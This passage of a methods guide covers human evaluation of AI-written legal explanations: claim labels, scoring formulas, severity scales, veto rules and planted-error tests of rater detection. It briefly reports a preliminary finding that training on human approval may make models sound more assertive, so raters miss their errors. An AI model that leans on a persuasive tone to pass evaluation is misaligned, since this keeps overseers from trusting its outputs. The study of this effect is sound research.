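| Question about a cited case | Fault the scholars found | Where a rater can check |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Cases they could not find (only without court sentences) | A case-law database |
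| Does it say what the explanation claims? | Invented content (only without court sentences) | The cited passage |
| Does it apply here? | State cases cited for a federal term, and cases about the same term in another statute | The court's name and the statute it was applying |
| Is it still good law? | A very old case that a later court had overturned | A citator, a service that lists how later courts treated a case |
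| Is the passage part of the court's ruling? | A sentence from a dissenting opinion | The full judgment |

A rater has to open the judgment and look up its later history to find the faults in the last three rows, because the sentence the model received doesn't show them.

The conditions were also unusually favorable, because researchers had already sorted the court sentences by hand and GPT-4 received only those they considered highly useful. These 1,853 sentences included 402 for "fermented liquor" but none for "leadership role in an organization." An ordinary search program would supply less useful sentences.

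Each term also had only one annotator, who judged both pairs, so readers can't tell how closely the two scholars would have agreed or whether one checked less thoroughly than the other. Having both scholars judge the same ten terms would have added only 20 comparisons.

### The LeMAJ labels and scores

Savelka and colleagues recorded preferences and comments. Enguehard and colleagues, who work at the legal AI company Robin AI and at Amazon Web Services, use labels that turn directly into scores. They designed the labels mainly for a language model that judges answers automatically, but people can apply them too. Each claim gets one of four labels:

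- **Correct:** true and relevant to the question.
- **Incorrect:** contains a factual error or something invented.
- **Irrelevant:** true, but not relevant to the question.
- **Missing:** important information that the answer left out, which the rater adds to the list.

If *C*, *I*, *R* and *M* are the numbers of correct, incorrect, irrelevant and missing claims, the scores are:

$$\text{Correctness} = \frac{C}{C+I} \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{C}{C+R} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{C}{C+M}$$

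Precision falls when an answer contains irrelevant material, and recall falls when it leaves something out. A fourth score, F1, combines the two, and Enguehard and colleagues use it as their measure of relevance:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

In their example, a model explains the payment terms of a services contract. Its claims that a separate schedule sets the terms and that customers must pay invoices within 45 days are both correct. They label its third claim, that an order form may set different terms, as irrelevant. The explanation omits the supplier's right to suspend services for late payment. Correctness is 2/2, while precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. Another lawyer could easily disagree about the order form, since a document that can change the 45-day limit seems relevant to a question about payment terms.

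Separate scores for correctness and recall can show where answers fall short. In a set of the company's own contract data, human reviewers labeled 901 claims correct, 24 incorrect, 362 irrelevant and 857 missing, which gives a correctness of 0.97 but a recall of only 0.51. The answers contained few false claims but left out almost half of what the reviewers thought they should include.

### Scoring the chair story

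The chair story from LegalStories shows how the formulas work on an explanation with a serious error. Leaving out the fictional party, a rater could list these claims about the law and the real case:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The law can hold you responsible for an outcome if you knew there was a high chance of it | Incorrect |
| *Garratt v. Dailey* is a case from 1955 | Correct |
| It involved the question of whether someone "knew with substantial certainty" | Correct |
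| The plaintiff was an elderly woman | Depends on the court's opinion |
| She fell and was injured | Depends on the court's opinion |
| (The court assumes that the person intended the result) | Missing |

The scores depend on how the rater labels the two details about the plaintiff:

| The two details are | Correctness | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and relevant | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
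| True but irrelevant | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| False | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

In the second row, no claim has become false, but correctness falls from 0.80 to 0.67 because the formula leaves out true claims that are irrelevant. Counting them as true, with (*C* + *R*)/(*C* + *R* + *I*), would keep correctness at 0.80 in both rows. In the third row, three of the five claims are false, but precision is still perfect because neither precision nor recall includes incorrect claims. F1 should therefore always be reported with correctness.

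Even the best row gives the story too high a score. The story gets the central rule wrong and still scores 0.80 for correctness, because the year of the case counts as much as the rule. If GPT-4 had added five more true and relevant details about the case, the score would have risen to 0.90.

Raters also need a rule for scoring errors that replace correct information. Enguehard and colleagues created faulty answers to train their automatic judge. When they changed a number or name, they labeled the changed detail only as incorrect. But when they rewrote a whole answer to contradict the reference, they labeled the new claims incorrect and the original ones missing, so the same mistake lowered two scores. In the chair story, the correct threshold isn't missing, since it appears in the discussion of *Garratt v. Dailey*.

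### Whether the labels help experts agree

To test the labels on people, Enguehard and colleagues chose 150 questions about 12 contracts from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, and had a model answer them. Two legal experts scored the answers on a five-point scale for correctness and for relevance. The experts also labeled the answers claim by claim, after a model had split them into claims, and the formulas turned the labels into scores. Agreement between the two experts was as follows:

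| Score | Five-point scale | Claim labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.77 (115 of 150 answers) | 0.88 (132 of 150) |
| Relevance | 0.53 (80 of 150) | 0.54 (81 of 150) |

The paper gives only decimals, but its figure for each contract is an exact fraction of the number of questions, so readers can work out the counts. This also shows that the figures are simply the share of answers on which the experts agreed, without a correction for chance.

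A gain of 17 answers in 150 is probably too large to be chance, but it may not mean that the experts judged the law more consistently. On the five-point scale, an expert with a small reservation could choose "mostly correct." With the labels, an answer gets the top score for correctness unless the expert marks something as false, so mild differences of opinion don't affect the score. Giving the experts the same list of claims also helps them agree. They may also have become familiar with the answers, since they judged them by both methods and the paper doesn't give the order.

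Chance could also explain much of the 0.88 agreement rate. Enguehard and colleagues say that more than 90 percent of the answers in their data are typically fully correct. If each expert independently found no error in 90 percent of the answers, the two would agree on about 82 percent by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement would then be about 0.33. The real value could be higher or lower, because the paper doesn't report how often each expert found an error.

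Agreement on relevance hardly changed. The shared list doesn't help the experts find omissions, because each expert has to notice them alone and decide whether they matter to the reader.

### What splitting can lose

Splitting a true sentence can produce false claims. "If a federal agency is a party, you have 60 days to appeal" is true, but a careless split produces "You have 60 days to appeal," which is false for most people. Splitting can also hide an error. If a model wrongly says that everyone has 60 days because a federal agency is always a party, a rater who sees only "Some appeals have a 60-day limit" will approve that claim. *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, found no criterion in the research it covers that guarantees splitting preserves truth. It also describes the evidence as mixed on whether splitting helps fact-checkers.

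In law, the safest approach is to keep a condition, exception, date or jurisdiction in the same claim as the rule it limits, even if the claim then contains two or three pieces of information. Someone should also compare the list of claims with the original text before rating begins. In a study by Min and colleagues, people correcting a model's list of atomic facts split 18 percent of the facts further and merged 34 percent.

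Claims can also be true individually but misleading together. Suppose an explanation for someone who has lost a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs says that the department is a federal agency and that the normal time limit for an appeal is 30 days. Both claims are true, but the reader will probably conclude that they have 30 days to appeal when they have 60. Min and colleagues give a milder example, a biography of Mary I of England that says she was queen and had earlier lost her place in the line of succession. Each fact can be supported, but the story makes little sense because the biography never explains how she regained her place.

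*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of how groups of AI models discuss news articles, points out that losing a caveat, a condition or contrary evidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even if there are many of them. It tests whether a selection of facts would give readers a significantly wrong understanding of the event. After labeling the claims, a legal rater can similarly ask what the intended reader would now do and whether that would be right. In the veteran's appeal, the reader might think day 40 was too late to appeal.

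### When raters mark the errors themselves

Researchers can also ask raters to highlight each passage that contains an error, without first splitting the explanation into claims. This method, called span annotation, preserves the context, but raters often highlight different passages.

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 Prolific workers to check short AI-written hotel advertisements against longer descriptions of the hotels. Two workers checked each of the 496 texts. The F1 score for the overlap between their highlights, where 1 is an exact match, was 0.28 for hotels with shorter descriptions and 0.34 for those with longer ones. When a match also required the same type of error, the scores fell to 0.11 and 0.20.

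Experts from the hotel search company trivago examined 60 of the highlights and found no error in 32. The team suspects that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as an error. False alarms were more common with longer descriptions. Only 24 percent of the workers passed the attention checks.

Stricter selection did not solve the problem. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test to check AI-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and soccer reports against data and highlight the errors. The researchers reviewed 108 of the highlights and judged 49 correct. Another 17 marked a real problem but gave it the wrong category, and 31 were wrong.

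None of these workers were lawyers, and lawyers might do better. But a lawyer who can't find a clause in a 100-page contract may make the same mistake as someone who can't find a swimming pool in a hotel description. Requiring a written reason for each highlight can reduce such false alarms.

Lawyers may also highlight different amounts of text for the same error. In the chair story, one might mark "a high chance" and another the whole sentence. Kasner and colleagues note that ordinary agreement coefficients don't work for highlights, because they require a fixed list of items that every rater judges. They also advise against using highlights alone to record omissions, since omitted text can't be marked.

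A shared list of claims solves the measurement problem, but any error in the list affects every rater who uses it. If an exception is lost when the explanation is split into claims, two raters can agree perfectly about a claim that isn't in the explanation. Raters should therefore see the full explanation next to the list and be able to report a bad split.

### How long the checks take

The reported times vary with the length of the text and the difficulty of finding the evidence:

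| Study | What people checked | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| Kasner and colleagues | Texts of about 118 words, with highlights | 2.2 minutes |
| Enguehard and colleagues | Answers about LegalBench contracts | 3 to 4 minutes |
| Enguehard and colleagues | Answers about the company's own contracts | 4.5 to 11 minutes |
| Min and colleagues | Biographies of 110 to 155 words, fact by fact | About 10 to 16 minutes |

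The last figure is estimated from the cost of $4 per biography and wages of $15 to $25 an hour. The LegalBench times are for reviews without the claim labels, so they don't show whether the labels save time.

These people checked texts against a contract, a set of data or Wikipedia, and none of them had to research the law. If finding and reading an authority took five minutes per claim, the five claims in the chair story would take 25 minutes, about four times as long as the Prolific raters had for a whole doctrine. A study can save time by having one lawyer find the authorities for all the claims and store the relevant passages. Two other lawyers can then label the claims independently, as long as they can open the full documents and look for authorities the first lawyer missed.

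## Grading how serious an error is

A claim-by-claim check counts the errors in an explanation but doesn't measure how serious they are. Suppose two explanations of how to sue over an injury in England each contain ten claims. One dates *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the leading case on negligence, to 1923 instead of 1932. The other gives the time limit for suing as six years, which applies to most contract claims, but the limit for injury claims is normally three. Each explanation has one error and scores 0.90 for correctness, but only the second could lead a reader to miss the deadline for suing.

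*Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) criticizes FActScore for this and for not counting omissions. Medical researchers have done the most to address the problem, by asking what could happen to a patient if someone relied on the text.

### A scale based on what the reader might do

The same question works in law. The following scale has three levels, with examples from explanations of injury claims in England:

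| Level | What a reader might do because of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Nothing different | Gives the wrong year for *Donoghue v Stevenson* |
| Serious | Make a wrong decision that they can probably put right | Sends a small claim to the High Court instead of the County Court, which costs time and money |
| Disqualifying | Lose a right, money or liberty that they may not get back | Gives the time limit as six years |

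The accuracy scale in the section on rating forms distinguished only between minor and serious errors. A third level covers errors so serious that readers should not see the explanation until someone has corrected them.

Raters need to know who the reader is to grade an error. The phrase "high chance" in the chair story could lead a student to a wrong answer in a test, which is serious, or lead someone who is being sued to give up a good defense, which is disqualifying.

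An error that makes the law look stricter than it is is not necessarily safer than one that makes it look more lenient. If an explanation wrongly gave the time limit for suing as one year, a reader injured two years ago might abandon a valid claim.

Some scales combine the severity of the harm with its likelihood. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) uses a scale from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic), where level 1 means minimal impact on clinical decisions and level 4 means a high probability of harmful decisions. An error that would rarely mislead a doctor but could kill the patient if it did is hard to place on such a scale. Asking about severity and likelihood in separate questions avoids this problem.

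### Harm ratings in the Med-PaLM studies

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, asked both questions about Med-PaLM, a medical model that Google had adapted from its general model Flan-PaLM. Both models, and other clinicians, answered 140 consumer health questions, such as how serious hepatitis A is. Nine clinicians then rated the answers without knowing who had written them, with one rater for each answer. They had to assume that a patient or doctor would act on the answer, and judge how severe the harm could be, from none to death, and how likely it was. They also marked wrong and missing content:

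| Source of the answers | Inappropriate or incorrect content | Important information missing | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | 16.1% | 47.2% | 29.7% |
| Med-PaLM | 18.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Clinicians | 1.4% | 11.1% | 5.7% |

Med-PaLM's answers had wrong or inappropriate content slightly more often than Flan-PaLM's, by about four answers in 140. Yet raters considered them potentially harmful only a fifth as often, probably because they left out much less. The clinicians' answers also suggest that omissions matter. Their percentages correspond to two answers with wrong content and eight that could cause harm, so the raters considered at least six answers potentially harmful without marking anything in them as wrong.

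The severity levels came from a scale that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) developed for harm that occurs during medical care. Singhal and colleagues warn that physicians often disagree about severity even in that setting, where they know far more about the case. The researchers call their own ratings subjective estimates, and they couldn't measure disagreement because only one person rated each answer.

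*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) tested the next version, Med-PaLM 2. For 1,066 questions, physicians compared its answers with those of other physicians. They chose which answer could cause more severe harm and, separately, which was more likely to cause harm. Med-PaLM 2 did better on both measures of harm but worse on inaccurate or irrelevant content. On a smaller set of questions, its answers were also longer, with a median of 794 characters against 338 for the physicians' answers, which left more room for both useful warnings and mistakes. Like other comparisons, these don't measure how many answers were dangerous.

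Both models are long obsolete, but in each study the error ratings and the harm ratings supported different conclusions, so measuring only one would have been misleading.

### Major and minor errors in clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, graded individual errors instead of whole answers. They used GPT-4 to write notes on 25 primary care consultations, in 18 experiments with different instructions and procedures. Two doctors checked each sentence of a note against the transcript, and each sentence of the transcript against the note. They labeled an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

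| Type of error | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. An individual hallucination was more than twice as likely as an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 77 percent of all major errors. A study that looked only for false statements would therefore have missed most of the errors that could harm a patient.

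The totals combine several experiments, so they don't describe any one system. One experiment, in which GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. In another series of experiments, better instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to zero, but hallucinations fell only from four to three. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product had used some of the tested instructions. Two authors scored how much harm the errors could do.

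Error rates also depend on the unit of measurement. *CARE* (2026) cites hallucination rates in medical summaries ranging from the 1 to 2 percent found by Asgari and colleagues to 42 percent in another study. The low figure is the share of sentences that were hallucinated, and the high figure is the share of summaries with at least one hallucination. Asgari and colleagues found 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes. If each was in a different note, 42 percent of their notes also had a hallucination. The real share is lower if some notes had several, but much of the gap between the studies could come from the units. Someone deciding which texts to release needs to know the share of texts with a major error.

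For major errors, Asgari and colleagues added a second grading adapted from the certification of medical devices. Its five levels depend partly on how many people an error could affect, so one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic." Considering the number of people affected is useful for published legal explanations, since thousands may read the same wrong deadline.

Their measure of likelihood is less useful because it doesn't show how often an error would harm a patient. It shows only how often the model makes the error, based on how many notes in 25 contain it, and ranges from "very low" (under 1 percent) to "very high" (over 90 percent).

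### Weighted criteria in HealthBench

Raters can also decide how much an error matters before anyone reads an answer. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians write criteria for answers in 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer gains points for content it should have and loses points for content it should not. Its score is:

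$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{sum of the points for all criteria met, positive and negative}}{\text{total positive points available}}$$

A similar rubric for the explanation of injury claims might give 8 points for the three-year limit, 6 for saying when the time starts to run, 4 for the special rule for children and 2 for suggesting legal advice. It might take off 10 points for stating a limit that is too long. An explanation that gives six years but gets everything else right would earn 12 points and lose 10, for a score of 2/20, or 0.10. It would score 0.60 if the rubric had no negative points.

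The penalty has less effect in a longer rubric. If 100 positive points were available and the explanation earned 92 of them, the same 10-point penalty would lower its score only from 0.92 to 0.82. Even with negative points, an explanation that contains a dangerous error can score well if it earns enough points elsewhere.

*Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric, as HealthBench does, but applies the same four criteria to every answer about British public health guidance: faithfulness, completeness, factual consistency and clarity. An answer fails on faithfulness if it adds any claim or advice that is not in the guidance, so a harmless remark counts the same as a dangerous dose. Using fixed criteria saves experts from writing a rubric for every question, but it leaves out the weights that HealthBench gives its criteria.

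Another benchmark, NOHARM, measures harm directly. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that the benchmark found potential for severe harm in up to 24.6 percent of cases across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools.

### What the QUEST review recommends

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 142 studies and develops a set of recommendations from them, called QUEST. Under QUEST, raters score accuracy and harm separately. In one worked example, a hospital uses the AHRQ scale to rate the harm that AI-written summaries of emergency notes could cause.

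Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 texts and six raters for clinical uses, and suggest 100 texts and four raters for medical education. The team retrains the raters and repeats the evaluation until they agree well enough, for example with an agreement coefficient of 0.7. It then calculates a mean or median for each quality.

The recommended numbers of texts reflect what researchers did in the larger studies in the review, not how many texts they need to detect rare errors. If raters found no severe error in 130 texts, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A mean or median would also hide one summary that could kill a patient among 129 harmless ones.

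Many medical studies don't measure harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization in which only one analyzed the risk to patients from the model's errors. *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3*, a study of answers about weight-loss surgery, considered harm only indirectly, through the correctness of the answers.

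Correctness scores are an imperfect substitute for ratings of how serious errors are. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, AI-written notes averaged 4.52 out of 5 for correctness but 4.06 for patient safety. Physicians' own notes showed a similar gap, at 4.90 and 4.50.

### Cardinal errors in German law exams

German law examiners have a related concept, the cardinal error, which is a mistake so fundamental that it should fail a script by itself. According to Nagl, examiners disagree about which errors count as cardinal. Strecker and colleagues therefore want every marking sheet to define these errors in advance and state the penalty, which can be deducted points or a lower grade than the points would give.

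The penalty for a cardinal error can decide whether a candidate passes. Suppose the pass mark is 4 out of 18, and a script earns 10 points but contains a cardinal error. If the marking sheet deducts three points for the error, the script passes with 7. If the sheet instead limits the script to 3 points, it fails.

German law requires examiners to apply the same standards to every script, which is a good reason to define disqualifying errors before marking. An examiner who decides halfway through that an error is fatal would have to go back and check the earlier scripts for it. In a rating study, researchers who decide after seeing the results could also, even unintentionally, treat an error as disqualifying because a competing model made it. They cannot rely on a grader to recognize such errors unprompted, since in a Polish study an AI judge gave high marks to texts that examiners had failed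 for cardinal errors.

For explanations of injury claims, the list of disqualifying errors might include a wrong time limit, the law of another country, and overruled law presented as current. It should also cover omissions, such as leaving out the time limit. Each item has to be specific enough for two raters to apply it the same way, such as "a time limit that differs from the statute" rather than "a fundamental legal mistake". Points on which the law is unsettled don't belong on the list, because a defensible reading should not disqualify an explanation.

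Examiners also may not penalize the same error twice. If a candidate makes a wrong decision early on and then reasons consistently from it, the resulting mistakes are follow-on errors. Raters can treat explanations the same way. If an explanation wrongly gives the limit as six years and then tells a reader injured in May 2026 that they have until May 2032, the wrong date follows from the wrong limit, so the two count as one disqualifying error. If it gave the date as May 2033, the arithmetic mistake would be a new error.

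### Averaging or a veto

A publisher could approve every explanation whose average score is high enough. Alternatively, it could use a veto rule, under which one disqualifying error blocks an explanation whatever its other scores. Suppose a publisher rates the two explanations of injury claims on four qualities and requires an average of at least 4:

| | Explanation with the wrong case year | Explanation with the wrong time limit |
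|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4 | 2 |
| Relevance | 4 | 5 |
| Completeness | 4 | 5 |
| Readability | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Averaging rule | Publish | Publish |
| Veto rule | Publish | Block |

Raising the required average wouldn't separate the two explanations, because their averages are the same. The second explanation's greater relevance and completeness offset its wrong time limit in the average, but they don't help a reader who sues too late.

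Averaging across raters creates the same problem. Suppose three people rate the accuracy of the second explanation, and only one looks up the time limit. That rater gives it a 2, and the other two find no error and each give it a 5. The average is 4, the same as the accuracy score of the explanation with the wrong case year. Under a veto rule, the one rater who found the error could stop publication. If all three had missed it, the explanation would have passed under either rule.

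The drawback is that raters sometimes report errors that aren't there. If each rater wrongly reports a disqualifying error in 5 percent of sound explanations, and the raters' mistakes are independent, a panel of three will block 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, of them. In a set of 101 sound explanations, the size of LegalStories, that would be about 14 false alarms. A report of an error should therefore hold the explanation back until a lawyer has checked the alleged error against the statute or judgment. At ten minutes each, 14 checks would take less than two and a half hours.

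A blocked explanation may need only a small correction. Changing "six" to "three" would make the second explanation better than the first, and the publisher could release it after another check. If the study also measures the model's accuracy, it must still count the original error, or the results will partly measure the lawyer's editing.

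## How often expert raters miss errors, and how to find out

A veto rule can stop a dangerous explanation only if at least one rater notices the error. The detection rate is the share of errors that a rater or panel catches. Without it, nobody can tell whether a high accuracy score means the explanations had few errors or the raters missed them.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how many errors ordinary raters overlook. They had language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some of the texts sound cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers from Prolific answered yes or no to whether each of 1,500 texts contained various kinds of error, and the researchers then carefully marked a sample of 300 themselves. The table gives the share of texts with a factual error,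 leaving out those in which the model refused the request:

| Style the model was told to use | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught about a fifth of the errors in the ordinary texts, more than half in the cautious texts and less than a tenth in the authoritative ones. Complicated language had little effect on how many errors they reported.

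The exact rates are uncertain. The researchers' percentages suggest samples of only about 50 to 60 texts per style, with 12 errors in 59 ordinary texts, for example. The researchers also knew which effect they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their marks were not strictly unbiased. Still, 12 errors in 59 texts would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 33 percent, well above the crowdworkers' 4.3 percent.

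These raters were not experts. They had to be native English speakers with a perfect approval record on Prolific, but they didn't need to know anything about the subject. The instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but their pay suggests they typically spent less than three minutes checking two texts for all the types of error.

### How a general impression affects the accuracy rating

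Hosking and colleagues also tested whether raters can judge accuracy separately from other qualities. They showed raters some texts next to the wrong prompt. For instance, a description of a kettle might appear as the answer to a prompt about a lamp. The mismatch made the text irrelevant but did not affect its accuracy, and the researchers told raters to judge factual errors regardless of the prompt.

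The raters correctly marked the mismatched texts as less relevant, but also reported more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters first form an opinion of the whole text, which then influences their answers about each type of error. This is the halo effect described in the section on rating forms.

The study provides some evidence for asking raters about errors before asking for an overall score. When people had just checked a text for errors, their overall scores matched the errors they had marked more closely than did the scores of people who had not checked. Without that check, an overall score is a poor guide to accuracy. Refusing to answer lowered the score far more than a factual error did, and texts that sounded more assertive tended to score higher (correlation 0.68). Length can also sway raters, as it did the lawyers in JUDGMENTBENCH.

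Training models on human approval may make their errors harder to notice by making the models sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained this way, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. However, Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the models also differed in other ways.

### What specialists overlook

Experts with legal training can also miss errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models wrote judgments for the exam that qualifies people to join Poland's National Board of Appeal. Some of the judgments cited statutes that don't exist or applied real ones to irrelevant points. The expert jury's first impression was that the texts were legally valid, though it eventually found serious faults.

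*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports a similar problem among American public defenders, some of whom said that misleading summaries were harder to catch than obvious citation errors. One gave the example of asking a commercial research tool whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The tool might describe a split among the state's courts and cite a real case, but a lawyer who reads the case will find no mention of a split.

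Courts also miss errors. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 debt collection cases in Los Angeles in which the court had granted a default judgment, which a creditor can win when the other side doesn't respond (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). In 4 percent of the cases, a major defect should have prevented the judgment. In 10 percent, inconsistencies should have reduced the award, and 32 percent contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first. People probably wrote most of these documents, but the reviewers' task was much like a rater's, because they had to compare a text with a list of legal requirements.

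None of these legal studies gives a detection rate. The audit, for example, covered only cases the court had approved, so it doesn't show how many defective ones the court rejected. To calculate a detection rate, researchers need texts whose errors they already know.

Medical journals have tested their reviewers for decades by planting errors in papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The researchers had planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each paper. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30 percent. In a smaller 1998 test, described in *The Peer Review Process*, no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors.

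Individual reviewers varied widely around these averages. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review, the number of major errors reviewers found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had the same 29 percent chance of catching each error, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4. Some reviewers were evidently much better at finding errors, or tried harder, so one rater's detection rate may not apply to another.

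Schroter and colleagues also randomly assigned the reviewers to a training workshop, a self-taught course or no training, and found that training made little difference. Cochrane, which reviews medical research, likewise concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection. Calibration can make raters more consistent, but it may not help them catch more errors.

Reviewers may have noticed more errors than these results show, because a reviewer who notices nine errors may mention only the three that matter most. Asking raters to list every error would avoid this.

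### What doctors caught in MEDEC

Doctors did better in a test that asked them directly whether a text contained an error. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024), in *MEDEC*, collected clinical texts that were either correct or contained one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. Two doctors checked 569 of them. They had to decide whether each text contained an error, identify the sentence and correct it. The table shows how often each doctor flagged a text with an error, and how often the doctor also chose the right sentence:

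| Planted error | Doctor 1: flagged text | Doctor 1: right sentence | Doctor 2: flagged text | Doctor 2: right sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 83% | 69% | 72% | 68% |
| Next step in care | 83% | 60% | 69% | 63% |
| Treatment | 72% | 68% | 73% | 70% |
| Drug | 80% | 72% | 82% | 76% |
| Cause of an infection | 73% | 73% | 43% | 29% |

The last row is unreliable because the full test set had only 18 such errors. When the results are weighted by how common each type of error was in that set, both doctors identified the right sentence about 66 percent of the time.

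One text shows why it matters which sentence a rater flags. A woman had fatigue, heartburn and the feeling of a lump in her throat. The planted error was that her doctor ordered a stool test instead of referring her for an endoscopy, an examination with a camera. Doctor 2 marked the text as correct. Doctor 1 flagged it, but for missing follow-up after an old cervical biopsy. Counting flags alone would credit Doctor 1 with catching the planted error, although both doctors missed it.

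The doctors also flagged many correct texts. Their overall accuracy was 80 and 72 percent. If they saw the same mix of correct and incorrect texts as in the full test set, they flagged about 22 and 28 percent of the correct ones.

Both the detection rates and the false alarms are probably higher than in an ordinary rating study, because the doctors knew they were looking for errors and about half the texts had one. A lawyer who has read 30 sound explanations in a row has less reason to suspect the next one.

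### Choosing and planting the errors

A researcher can run a similar test inside a rating study by adding explanations with known errors. The errors should resemble those that models really make:

| Type of error | Sound explanation | With the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Changed threshold | The person must have known "with substantial certainty" that the harm would occur | The person must have known there was "a high chance" of it |
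| Dropped exception | The limit for an appeal is 30 days, or 60 if a federal agency is a party | The limit for an appeal is 30 days |
| Overruled case | The Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 2022 | Courts apply the "undue burden" test from *Casey* |
| Misdescribed case | *Obergefell v. Hodges* established a right to same-sex marriage | *Obergefell v. Hodges* left the question to the states |

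The threshold error in the chair story is a realistic example because GPT-4 made it. Court filings are another source of realistic errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026) sorted the citation errors in real filings into types, then planted such errors in 1,300 excerpts.

Planted errors can be too easy to find. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, planted errors in Japanese newspaper articles by automatically replacing words and numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 achieved an F1 score of 0.52 at locating these errors, but only 0.17 at locating errors that the newspaper had printed and later corrected. Some of the replacements also sounded unnatural, which made them easier to spot. People may not show the same gap, but their detection rate for planted errors could well overstate how often they catch real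 ones.

Removing an exception takes particular care because the same fact may appear elsewhere in the text. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried to remove 126 facts completely from clinical notes. Forty-four percent of the attempts failed a later check, mostly because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. Omissions are still worth testing because they are hard to catch. *From Process to Evidence* points out that the only way to find a missing authority is to repeat the legal research.

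A second lawyer should confirm that each planted error is wrong and that the rest of the explanation is sound. If a planted error is actually true, a rater who correctly accepts it will appear to have missed an error. In *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewed medical texts with planted errors and found problems in roughly 5 to 12 percent of them, depending on the language, including wrong labels, outdated procedures and corrections that didn't apply.

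### Running the test

The researcher mixes the altered explanations with the others, without telling raters which ones were altered or how many there are. A study the size of LegalStories could add 20 explanations with one planted error each and 20 that a lawyer has confirmed to be sound. Only about one explanation in seven would contain a planted error. At the LegalStories price of about $8 per explanation for three opinions, rating the extra 40 would cost about $320, plus the lawyers' time to prepare them.

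The altered explanations should match the rest in length, format and tone. No rater should see both the original and the altered version of a text, because comparing them would reveal the change. The consent form can mention that the study includes quality checks. Afterward, the researcher should tell raters which statements were false so that nobody leaves misinformed about the law.

The researcher also has to decide beforehand what counts as catching an error. The rater should have to mark the false statement or name the missing exception, as in the right-sentence columns for MEDEC, and not just give a low accuracy score.

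A rater who flags everything would catch every error, so the researcher also counts false alarms on the sound explanations. In a study by Liu and colleagues, which tested AI models rather than human raters, GPT-5 caught 84.4 percent of the planted citation errors, but its F1 score, which false alarms lower, was only 0.55. If both figures come from the same counts, about six in ten of its reports were false alarms.

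A lawyer should look up each apparent false alarm before it counts against the rater, because the rater may have found a real error that everyone else missed. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes that clinicians had written on medical consultations, and every one differed from the transcript in at least one important way.

### How precise the result is

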